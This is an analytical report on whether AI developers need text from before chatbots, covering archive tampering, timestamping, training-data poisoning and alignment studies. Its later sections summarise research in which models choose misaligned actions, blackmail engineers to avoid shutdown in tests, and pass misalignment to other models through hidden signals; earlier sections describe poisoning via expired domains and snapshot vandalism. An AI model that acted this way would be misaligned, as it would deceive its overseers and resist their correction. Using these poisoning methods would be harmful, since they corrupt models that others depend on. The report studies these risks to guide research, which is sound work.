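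A central store also creates new dangers, as Burden and colleagues acknowledge. Hackers could leak its contents or quietly add AI-written text, and the trustee would have to stay independent for decades. Burden and colleagues also suggest keeping several separate collections, which would be safer because staff could compare the copies.

### Is old text essential, and who has it?

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a developer can do without old snapshots, because the company gathered its web pages after ChatGPT came out. But Microsoft is not a newcomer, and few start-ups have a crawl that large. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* disputes the broader theory, which it attributes to American regulators, that scarce data will entrench the largest technology companies. Old text is useful to a newcomer, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is indispensable, so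 a claim under Article 102 would probably fail.

Most old web text is not exclusive to any company, because anyone can download Common Crawl's snapshots. The greater risk to newcomers is that publishers will get these snapshots deleted. Lawmakers who want to help could start by giving nonprofit archives a clear right to keep what they have already saved.

According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), large technology companies control the vast majority of data generated online, including private data such as emails and searches. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that closed platforms hold more text than the whole indexed web.

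But the companies can't use all of this text themselves. WhatsApp has encrypted messages from end to end since 2016, so Meta has no readable archive of them. Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act also stops the large platforms from combining personal data across their services unless users consent, and the European Commission reports that a significant share of users refuse. Ribera Martinez criticizes this rule for holding back the platforms' AI services for reasons that have little to do with opening up markets, but it does reduce the advantage that worries Burden and colleagues. Regulators could go further and ban all training on old private messages, which would put newcomers on more equal terms without giving more companies access to those messages.

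### Could privacy law allow sharing?

The Google decision shows how hard it would be to anonymize email. Google must remove account names and precise times, then delete queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms such as full names and street addresses. Each remaining user must be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. A search for "weather Lyon" can pass these tests, but an email is long, full of names, and often mentions things that only two people know, so the same filters would remove almost all the useful text.

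Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, also warned the Commission that its method might not be enough in other cases. The method protects the person who typed a query, but the people named in the query have separate rights under EU privacy law. Federated learning would leave the emails where they are, but a model trained on them can still memorize passages and repeat them to strangers.

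Asking users for consent is more realistic. The Digital Markets Act already lets people download or transfer their own posts from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. A trustee could invite them to donate what they wrote before 2022, with dates from the platform's records. Volunteers would not be typical users, and they would have to leave out other people's messages, but the collection would contain everyday writing.

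### What authors would lose

A company that holds a copy of a news article may not have the right to pass it on. A law that forced it to share the copy would have to override the publisher's copyright or require payment. Authors would also lose the power to refuse, which is most of their bargaining power. The pricing formula for Google's search data would be a bad deal for them, because it is based on the cost of sharing, and copying text costs almost nothing.

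*Training Data Governance* (Fagan, 2026) describes a related conflict in which AI summaries draw readers away from the websites that publish original text, while AI developers increasingly depend on such text. If the law made access too cheap, it could weaken the incentive to produce the new writing that developers will need.

Relying only on private deals also puts smaller AI companies at a disadvantage because, according to ProMarket, they lack the specialized staff and capital that large licenses require. A collective license with published prices would let any developer buy access and spare individual authors from negotiating alone. It would need to let authors opt out.

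### The reply from precaution

Burden and colleagues concede that nobody knows how badly contamination will affect future AI, but argue that lawmakers should act anyway because the damage to the data supply will become harder to repair. This is a strong argument for preserving old text, because a spare copy costs little and nobody can recreate an archive after the last copy is gone.

It is a weaker argument for compulsory sharing, because a legislature can still order companies to share in 2030 if a shortage turns out to be real, as long as the text still exists. Waiting could hurt start-ups that fail in the meantime, but few companies seem to be asking for such access now. Burden and colleagues themselves note a lack of complainants. The cost of suing probably explains some of that, and the free snapshots may also contribute.

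## How can a text be shown to be old and human-written?

A text is old and human-written if it existed by a certain date, nobody has changed it since, and a person wrote it. Technical evidence can establish the first two facts. The best kind is a file fingerprint that somebody published at the time, but hardly any web page from before 2022 seems to have one. People mostly rely on the date to judge whether a person wrote the text.

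Johnson (2021), in *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping*, argues that proving a journal existed before AI could have generated it also proves that a human wrote it. When Johnson published this argument in November 2021, GPT-3 could already write a plausible forum post but hardly a consistent diary, so a 2021 date is better evidence of human authorship for a long, coherent text than for a short one.

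| Evidence | Existed by the date? | Unchanged since? | Written by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date shown on a web page | Weak evidence | No evidence | Weak evidence |
| Capture in a web archive | Yes, if the archive is reliable | Yes, if the archive is reliable | Probably, if the date is early |
| Fingerprint published at the time | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the date is early |
| Printed copy from the time | Yes, if the copy is genuine | Yes, if the copy is genuine | Probably, if the date is early |
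| Author's signed promise | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, if the author is honest |

### Page dates and archive captures

Anyone who can edit a web page can usually edit its date, and even reputable publishers leave the old date on revised text. The Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes a *New York Times* article that the newspaper revised without adding a notice or changing the date. Earlier captures in the Wayback Machine revealed the change.

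A capture is better evidence because it usually comes from someone other than the publisher. According to IIPC's *WARC 1.0*, the WARC files that archives use store each page with information about how the crawler collected it. Skeptric's *Unique Key for Web Captures* notes that the files also hold a fingerprint of each page's content. The fingerprint reveals accidental damage, but someone who can rewrite the stored page can also rewrite the fingerprint, so the evidence is only as reliable as the archive. A talk reproduced in DSHR's Blog (2020) warns that people have so fully accepted archives as a "neutral arbiter of the web's history" that they are unprepared for one that is wrong or dishonest.

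Outsiders can sometimes change what an archive displays without breaking into it. *Rewriting History* (2017) describes how Lerner, Kohno and Roesner made the Internet Archive's 2011 capture of the Reuters home page show new text and pictures to every visitor. They bought a domain that nobody owned any longer but from which the old page still loaded some of its content. The archive's stored files stayed the same, and the archive soon added a defense.

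Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) found ways around such defenses in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*. They used their own websites to test eight archives. In seven of them, including the Wayback Machine, they could change how an archived page looked after its capture. They could fool all eight during the capture itself, for example with a page whose code stays inactive on the original site but runs in the archive's copy.

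These attacks matter more to a historian or a court than to someone collecting old text for AI. A developer who takes text from Common Crawl's files reads what the crawler stored without running the page's code. In Kirchner and colleagues' attacks, the site's owner also had to prepare the page before the capture. If a site sent the crawler a special page in 2019, the capture is a poor record of what readers saw, but its text still existed in 2019.

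An employee or hacker who can change the stored files is a greater danger. The best protection is for several independent institutions to keep copies. DSHR's Blog (2017) describes LOCKSS, a system in which libraries compare their copies and repair any that differ, so an attacker would have to change many of them at once. Old training sets have some of this protection by accident. For example, research groups downloaded the 2019 dataset C4 before ChatGPT came out, so anyone who doubts one copy can compare it with another.

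### Hashes and timestamps

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Peter Todd, who developed the free timestamping service OpenTimestamps, uses a file containing the words "Hello World!" as an example. Its SHA-256 hash begins with 03ba204e. Suppose an archive has this file and three others. It hashes each file, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pairs together:

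h₁ = hash("Hello World!") = 03ba204e…

h₁₂ = hash(h₁ followed by h₂)

h₃₄ = hash(h₃ followed by h₄)

root = hash(h₁₂ followed by h₃₄)

This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. Suppose the archive printed the root in a newspaper on June 1, 2021. To prove that the first file existed then, the archive gives a checker the file, h₂ and h₃₄. The checker recomputes the root and compares it with the one in the newspaper. If someone had changed the file to "Hello world!", the roots would not match. The method works for huge collections because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of files it can cover. For 750 million files, the checker needs only about 30 hashes besides the file.

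The date in this example comes from the newspaper, but a text can also be dated digitally. Under a 2001 internet standard, Adams, Cain and colleagues' *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, a trusted organization adds the current time to a hash and signs both. The organization never receives the text, and the standard forbids it to identify who requested the timestamp, so the timestamp doesn't show who wrote the text.

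OpenTimestamps instead puts the root of a hash tree into Bitcoin's blockchain, a public record with a time on every block. Todd thinks these times are almost certainly accurate to within a day. Changing an old block would mean redoing the large amount of computation behind it and every later block, as Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* explains.

A timestamp made today can't prove that a text dates from 2021. It records when somebody submitted the text's hash, and the hash doesn't show when the text was written or whether a person wrote it. If an archive timestamps a 2021 snapshot now, the timestamp proves only that the snapshot existed in December 2026. This is still worth doing because it makes later tampering detectable, but it can't reveal changes made between 2021 and 2026.

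#### How much old text has a timestamp?

In 2017, Todd combined the hashes of 750 million Internet Archive files into one tree and put its root into the Bitcoin blockchain. The files were books, films, music and software. According to Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology*, the work did not yet cover the web pages in the Wayback Machine.

It apparently never did. When the Mastodon user verpcr later asked about timestamping uploads and web captures, Todd replied that there had been "no progress unfortunately". By then, the page for looking up the 2017 timestamps had been offline for more than five years. The root is still in the blockchain, but checking a book against it also requires the other hashes on the path from that book to the root.

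Common Crawl (2025) describes a partnership, announced in 2024, to record hashes of its data on a blockchain. Any hash recorded under that agreement dates from 2024 at the earliest, so showing that a 2019 crawl wasn't altered in its first five years still depends on trust in Common Crawl and on copies held by others.

Archives can avoid this gap for new captures. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* describes WACZ, a newer format that includes a hash of every item and lets archivists sign a capture. Webrecorder's *WACZ Signing and Verification* explains how to add a trusted timestamp to the signature. Starling Lab urges archivists to timestamp everything from the start.

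Timestamps also need maintenance. Johnson points out that Bitcoin may one day become insecure, so somebody must record its history in a successor system before that happens, and a single gap would break the chain. Hashing methods age too. Researchers have already made pairs of different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older method that WARC files commonly use. But nobody is known to have made a new file that matches the SHA-1 hash of an existing one, which is what a forger of old pages would need to do.

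### Paper and offline copies

A printed book is hard to alter without leaving traces, and copies in different libraries can be compared. The year on the title page is weaker evidence. A print-on-demand company can print "2019" in a book it makes in 2026, and a reprint can add a new introduction under the old copyright notice. A library's record of when it received the copy is more reliable.

A scan is a new file, so the evidence for the text's age is the paper it came from. A company that uses a language model to correct scanning errors may also change some of the author's words. Someone could find these changes by checking the text against the paper copy. A company that destroys its books after scanning them can't do this unless it finds another copy.

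A disk or tape that has been in storage since 2021 can also help show that a text is old. The dates on its files prove little, because anyone can set a computer's clock to the wrong year. Its value as evidence depends on who kept it and whether they recorded when it went into storage. GitHub's reels of film on Spitsbergen are unusually good evidence, because GitHub announced the deposit at the time and film is much harder to alter than a file.

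### Tampering with training data

Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied such lists of images in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Content can change after the list's makers have checked it, and when a domain expires, anyone can buy it and put something else there. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. They found no evidence that anyone had done this.

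If the list includes a hash for each item, a downloader can reject anything that has changed. Six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. But the check also rejects harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original hashes. Many of the others may only have been resized or compressed. Old web pages would have the same problem, because a new menu or advertisement changes the hash even if the article is the same.

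A small amount of planted text can change a model's behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase, but 100 were too few. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

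A full copy saved in 2021 protects a developer from expired domains and anything an attacker planted later. A 2021 list of web addresses gives no such protection, because the developer must download the content from today's web. Even a full copy contains anything that was wrong when it was made. Carlini and colleagues showed that someone could vandalize a Wikipedia article shortly before one of the site's regular snapshots, which would keep the vandalism even if editors fixed the live article within minutes. They estimated that an attacker could have vandalized 6.5 percent of English articles this way if Wikipedia had not blocked the attacker first.

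### Can anyone verify new human writing?

For text written since 2022, even a perfect timestamp doesn't help to show whether a human wrote it. The simplest evidence is the author's word, which the Authors Guild's certificate for human-authored books relies on. A signed promise gives an author something to lose by lying, but a reader can't check whether the promise is true.

Records of the writing process are stronger evidence. Many word processors save earlier versions of a document, and some programs log every keystroke. A long history of false starts, cuts and rewritten paragraphs suggests that a person worked on the text. But someone can retype a chatbot's essay from a second screen, and software can imitate an editing history. Cheating is much harder when people write in a supervised room without phones or internet access. The organizer can also hash and timestamp each text there as soon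 as the writer finishes.

#### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a company adds to its model's output. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model picks from the favored half slightly more often than it otherwise would. A person writing without the key will pick favored tokens about half the time, or around 100 times in a text of 200 tokens. If a checker with the key finds 130, the text almost certainly has the watermark, because fewer than one in 50,000 human texts of that length would have so many by chance.

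A watermark is good evidence that a model wrote a text, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a person did. The text may come from a model that doesn't add watermarks, or somebody may have removed the watermark by rewording the text. People can also run open models on their own computers and switch the watermark off. Even if every large AI company obeyed the EU's marking rules, a collector couldn't treat all unmarked text as human.

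AI-text detectors work without the AI company's cooperation, but they make too many mistakes to certify a single text as human-written. They are more useful for judging whole collections. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) measures how varied a collection's vocabulary is, how often it contains rare word sequences, and how much three small language models differ in their predictability scores for each document. It then calculates how far these results are from those of a reference sample.

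Like the earlier tests of detectors, this method needs old text as its reference. The researchers tested it only on English and on a small scale, and assumed nobody was trying to fool it. Their first way of setting the threshold flagged clean collections four times as often as intended, though a better calibration mostly fixed this.

#### How much could people produce?

A collector can check a random sample of essays instead of supervising every writer. Suppose a publisher collects thousands of essays, picks 300 at random, interviews their writers and goes through the drafts. If none turns out to be AI-written, the share in the whole collection is probably below 1 percent, because if it were 1 percent or more, the sample would include at least one AI-written essay more than 95 percent of the time. The real share could be higher if the investigators miss some of the AI-written essays they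 examine.

With supervision and spot checks, a university or company could produce new text that is at least as certain to be human-written as most web pages from 2021. At the earlier estimate of $45,000 per million tokens for commissioned writing, a million-token test collection is affordable even with the cost of supervision. New text can therefore replace old text when someone needs a small collection and only cares that people wrote it. Nobody could afford to replace pretraining data this way, since the 30 trillion tokens that Microsoft used for pretraining would cost $1.35 trillion.

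## Does alignment research need text from before chatbots?

Most alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, doesn't need text from before chatbots. Researchers concerned about how training text about AI affects models have had more success adding new text than removing existing text, and hidden traits in AI-written text seem to spread to models trained on it only under narrow conditions. Text from before chatbots is much harder to replace in experiments that test whether a model learned some troubling behavior from earlier chatbots.

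### Stories about dangerous AI

A model learns from its training text how different kinds of characters behave. If the AIs in that text mostly lie and resist shutdown, a model that developers tell to act as an AI assistant may do the same. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, where misalignment means acting against people's intentions. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner still calls the idea "pretty hypothetical".

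Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model received this text unchanged. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents that discuss AI or describe hostile nonhuman minds, about 9 percent of the web text. For the other two, they kept everything and added about 1 percent machine-written documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other.

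The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice of two actions. In one question, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions like the added documents | Other questions |
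|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Answering at random would score 50 percent, so the 51 percent in the third row is weak evidence that the model had learned to prefer misconduct. The added documents made no difference on the other questions. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger.

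All four models went through the same later training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. With an added prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now also chose it less often than the unfiltered model, which the simple version of the hypothesis does not predict. Adding examples of well-behaved AIs lowered average scores on general capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

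These models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, so the test measured which answer they picked rather than how they would act. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind and left out reinforcement learning, which large developers use heavily.

#### Would a cutoff date help?

Filtering out text written after ChatGPT's release would have done little in this experiment, because nearly all of the web text predates the release. The text came from DCLM, a public dataset built from Common Crawl captures made between 2008 and 2022. The model trained on it chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and filtering by topic reduced that to 31 percent.

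Stories about hostile machines are much older than chatbots. A commenter on Turner's essay points out that a corpus free of misaligned AI became impossible once *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out, with its murderous computer HAL 9000. Even a corpus that stopped at 1930 could include Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers kill nearly all of humanity. An early cutoff would still reduce the amount of such text, because people have written far more about AI since 2022, but a topic filter can do that for text of any date.

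Removing every mention of AI from the corpus would not make it neutral. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble. Old novels contain many loyal servants but also some who poison their employers, and an assistant could absorb traits from either.

#### Adding better examples

After earlier Claude models blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down, researchers at Anthropic tried adding text to the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the company's safety training had covered conversations but not tasks in which the model uses tools. In those tasks, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, most likely through science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

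Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on 14 million tokens of machine-written stories about AIs that behave well. Misconduct fell significantly, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. In related work, Anthropic researchers found that documents about a model's intended behavior made later alignment training more effective at every amount they tried. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts earlier, by inserting short reflections from the desired assistant into ordinary documents throughout pretraining.

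OpenAI had less success when it trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents showing good and bad AI behavior had the expected effects on the original questions, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document mostly did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that training on text about the subject at all may matter more than whether the AIs in the text behave well.

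Later training can also override what a model has read. For *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When tested on cases where the fair choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples favored the cheapest crew over the fair one, that rate fell to 13 percent, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

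These studies support the idea that pretraining text affects how a model behaves, especially in situations that later training doesn't cover. But they don't support going back to old text, because the most effective remedy was new text that language models wrote for the purpose. A developer who refused all AI-written text couldn't use that remedy.

### Can AI-written text carry hidden traits?

A topic filter can't remove something in a text that no reader can see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that models can pass on traits this way. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy never received the instruction about owls, but it named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent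 of the time, up from 12 percent.

The effect also occurred with harmful traits. In another experiment, the lists came from a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. A copy trained on those numbers gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for copies trained on numbers from ordinary models.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student model will tend to move toward its teacher in a simplified case. Both models start with the same parameters, and the teacher's parameters then change by a tiny amount Δ. Let J be a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter, so that the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to match those outputs, its parameters move in proportion to

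JᵀJΔ

To see whether this movement has anything in common with the teacher's own change, we multiply the two together:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. The proof depends on both models having the same J, which is only guaranteed if they start from the same parameters. The experiments fit this requirement, since numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano had no reliable effect on a Qwen model, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share a starting point, could influence each other.

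Even with a shared starting point, the effect is fragile in models that researchers can inspect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the original parameters. In one test, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent, but only when the model was given the same opening instructions as in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud"). Without them, the share was 12.9 percent. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters or removed the markers that divide a conversation into turns.

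Text scattered over the web meets few of these conditions. Developers train all of a model's parameters during pretraining, and most web pages have no opening instructions or conversation markers. The AI-written pages come from many models, most of which don't share a starting point with the model being trained. Hidden traits therefore seem unlikely to spread far through ordinary web crawls. Nobody has ruled this out, because these experiments fine-tuned models on the output of a single teacher. Nief and colleagues also could not inspect OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues found the strongest effects.

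The risk is more realistic when a company trains a new version of a model on output from an older version with the same starting parameters. But the company then knows where the text came from and can leave it out without limiting its training data to text from before 2022.

Visible traits, such as how chatbots talk about themselves, spread more easily than those carried by hidden signals, because the web now contains many examples of them. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included text that ChatGPT had written.

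### A model that has never read a chatbot

These examples make it hard to interpret what models say about themselves. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems* (2023) calls such statements "spurious" as evidence of inner states, because they reflect imitation of human writing, human feedback during training and explicit instructions. Text by earlier chatbots gives models another source to imitate. A model that claims to have feelings, resists shutdown or remarks that it is probably in a test may be repeating what other chatbots have said.

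A model trained only on text from before chatbots could serve as a control. If it behaves the same way as models trained on newer text, imitation of chatbots can't explain the behavior.

The obvious experiment uses two training sets of equal size, one from crawls before June 2020 and one from crawls in 2026. June 2020 is a better cutoff than ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because a corpus that ran until then would contain the kind of text the experiment has to exclude. In June 2022, for example, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published a conversation in which the chatbot LaMDA claimed to have feelings and to fear being turned off, and news sites around the world reprinted parts of it.

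#### What else differs between the two models?

If a model trained only on text from before chatbots behaved differently from one trained on newer text, chatbot transcripts would be only one possible reason. The newer text also has more news about AI, more arguments about whether AI is dangerous, and more research on how to test AI. The model trained on older text would have no information about recent events and might handle the idea of an AI assistant poorly.

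A better design trains both models on the old corpus, but replaces 1 percent of it with chatbot transcripts for one model and with human conversations of similar length and subject for the other. Both models then train on the same history and fiction. Northen and Wang (2026) used a similar control in *Teach reality, not ethics*, where they trained models on documents about ecology. They wrote a second collection with the same length, style and structure but no living things, and found that training on it did not improve a model's decisions.

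Suppose the model trained with transcripts identifies a trial as a possible test 20 percent of the time, and the other model does so 15 percent of the time. The transcripts then account for 5 percentage points, and most of the behavior must come from something else. The researchers would need to train several models of each kind, because a 5-point gap between just two models could be due to chance.

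The models must also be large enough to show the behavior. If neither ever responds as though it might be in a test, the experiment can't show why a larger model does.

Later training can spoil the comparison too. Most public collections of example conversations contain answers that language models wrote. The developers of talkie, a model pretrained only on text from before 1931, used AI feedback to teach it to converse, and a smaller version came out of this training "speaking in listicles", according to a passage quoted by Willison. An experiment that avoids this influence needs conversations written by people. In 2023 the data company Databricks published 15,000 examples written by its employees, which may be enough for a first attempt.

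#### Feelings, shutdown and suspicion

A control model trained only on text from before chatbots would be least useful for testing claims about feelings. People in that text often say they are happy, hurt or afraid, so the model would probably say so too. It couldn't be imitating chatbots, but it could still be imitating humans, which is the more serious objection.

Text from before chatbots could help explain why chatbots deny having feelings. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* describes experiments from 2025 in which models from three companies tended to give stock denials, such as "As an AI language model, I do not have direct subjective experience". When a prompt told them to focus on their own act of focusing, they often reported an experience. If a model learned to deny feelings only when its training text included chatbot transcripts,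 its denials would be poor evidence about what goes on inside it.

Researchers have to filter training text by topic to deal with imitation of humans. In Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested training an AI on text that never mentions consciousness, then describing consciousness to it. If the AI replied that it had been feeling the same thing but didn't know how to say so, Sutskever thought that would be worth taking seriously.

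*Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, tries to turn this idea into a project. Its critics point out that fiction is full of people wondering, remembering and wanting. A filter strict enough to remove all of that would leave a model unable to understand questions about consciousness, while a looser one would leave enough human examples for the model to work out the concept. The proposal suggests training a second model for comparison, on text with a different philosophical concept removed. If that model reconstructs its missing concept just as easily, the first model's result probably reflects how models learn rather than what they experience.

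Studying resistance to shutdown requires filtering the training text by both date and topic, since older text includes fictional AIs that resist shutdown, such as HAL 9000. A date filter alone would probably work best for studying whether models suspect they are being tested. People before 2020 wrote about exams and psychology experiments, but very little about AIs that notice they are in a safety test. If a model trained without chatbot transcripts still said it was being tested, the most natural explanation would be that it had inferred this from the situation.

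### Has anyone run the experiment?

Nobody appears to have published a study of these behaviors that separates text from before chatbots from later text. The nearest match is talkie, which has a modern twin with the same design and amount of training computation, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. But their training texts differ by nearly a century of history as well as by chatbots. On the consciousness project, a commenter on the LessWrong proposal reports having trained models with about 3 billion parameters and plans to train some with 8 billion. Most of the recent work has gone into the filters, because critics could dismiss a positive result by finding a single relevant document that the filters had missed.

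A small version of the dated experiment is affordable. Each model in Tice and colleagues' study took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip that rents for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. Two such models, one of each kind, would cost $80,000 to $120,000, and four of each would cost at most about half a million dollars. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text would need about 26 times as much computing and cost $1 million to $1.6 million. The LessWrong proposal estimates $3 million to $30 million for its experiment because it calls for models at least that large, the only ones expected to give interesting results, and ideally one with a trillion parameters.

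### Which projects need a dated corpus?

Filtered recent text is a poor substitute for pre-chatbot text in the control experiment. Even if Visokay and colleagues' main detector worked as well on the web as it did on a benchmark, about one in eight of the English pages left after filtering would still contain AI-written text. The filter would also have to remove human-written pages that quote or discuss chatbots. Selecting pages with an early capture date excludes nearly all of both kinds without anyone having to identify them.

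| Research question | Text it needs | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Do good examples improve a model's behavior? | Any corpus, plus new stories about AI | 14 million to 5.5 billion tokens of stories |
| Does discussion of AI make behavior worse? | Any corpus, with and without that topic | About 500 billion tokens |
| Do hidden traits pass between models? | Output from a known model | About 10,000 short examples |
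| Did a model learn a behavior from chatbots? | Text captured before June 2020 | 500 billion tokens for a small model, 1.4 trillion for a large one |

Enough old text for the last row is already public. The pre-2022 part of RedPajama-V2 has about 27 trillion tokens, mostly from before June 2020, and the small experiment needs less than 2 percent of that. A university group could therefore start with the question about suspected tests, using two or three small models of each kind. Even if the models were too small to detect a test, the group would have working filters and a set of human-written conversations for a larger attempt.

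## Do valid tests of AI need text from before chatbots?

Some tests of AI need text from before chatbots, but for most it matters more that the model has never seen the test material. Text that is certainly both human-written and unseen is hard to find. People wrote almost every web page from 2019, but AI developers have probably trained models on those pages. An article published last week can't be in an existing model's training data, but a chatbot may have written it.

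| Text | Did a person write it? | Has the model seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public, from before chatbots | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Private, from before chatbots | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| Public, newer than the model | Uncertain | No |
| Newly commissioned, with supervision | Almost certainly | No, until someone publishes it |

Private old text and commissioned text do well on both counts, but they are harder to get. The owner of a private archive has to agree to share it, and supervised writing is expensive.

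### Human examples for detectors

The case for old text is strongest for AI-text detectors, because their developers use it to count false alarms and to provide human examples for training. For example, *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (Rehman and Islam, 2026) took its human examples from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, because the collection dates from 2019.

In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) used 2,250 company blog posts that the Wayback Machine captured between 2008 and 2022. A language model summarized each post as a short brief, and five models each wrote a new post from that brief, for a total of 11,250 AI posts. Madler then trained a classifier to tell human posts from AI posts by their structure alone. For example, AI posts more often stated their main point before the first section and repeated it at the end. The classifier scored 97 out of 100 on a measure that gives human and AI posts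 equal weight, and 96 after the models had reworded their posts.

The five models had probably trained on some of the original posts and could have copied from them. Madler found a shared sequence of 13 words in only 0.19 percent of the pairs, so copying can't explain the result.

The dates are a bigger problem. All the human posts are from before ChatGPT and all the AI posts are from August 2026, so the classifier may partly be separating old posts from new ones. Madler tested this by trying to predict a human post's publication date from its structure, and did little better than chance. But three-quarters of the captures date from 2020 to 2022, so this test reveals little about how people write blog posts in 2026. Some of the "human" posts may also be AI-written, since companies were already selling marketing tools built on GPT-3 by 2021. Visokay and colleagues point out that when a detector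 flags early AI text in an old collection, this counts as a false alarm and makes the detector look worse than it is.

An earlier cutoff avoids that problem. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) collected 34,925 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 of these abstracts and used the rest to set the threshold at which each detector flagged 1 percent of human abstracts.

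A detector trained on a model's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. Detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company usually did well too, but sometimes failed suddenly. For Meta, such detectors caught 99.2 percent of rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, the company's next model in the study. Running all 23 specialized detectors together caught almost all rewrites but also flagged one in eight human abstracts. The commercial detector Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 80 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

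Old text can't reveal such misses, so researchers need fresh output from each new model to find them.

Organizations with their own archives from before chatbots can measure a detector's false-positive rate on the kind of text they receive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays as AI-written, but the false-positive rate of one, GPTZero, rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts. This increase matters to a university that treats a "mixed" verdict as evidence of cheating.

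### How long does an old baseline last?

People's writing changes, so a false-positive rate measured on old text may be wrong for new text. This error is hard to measure today because that would take a large collection of recent writing known to be human.

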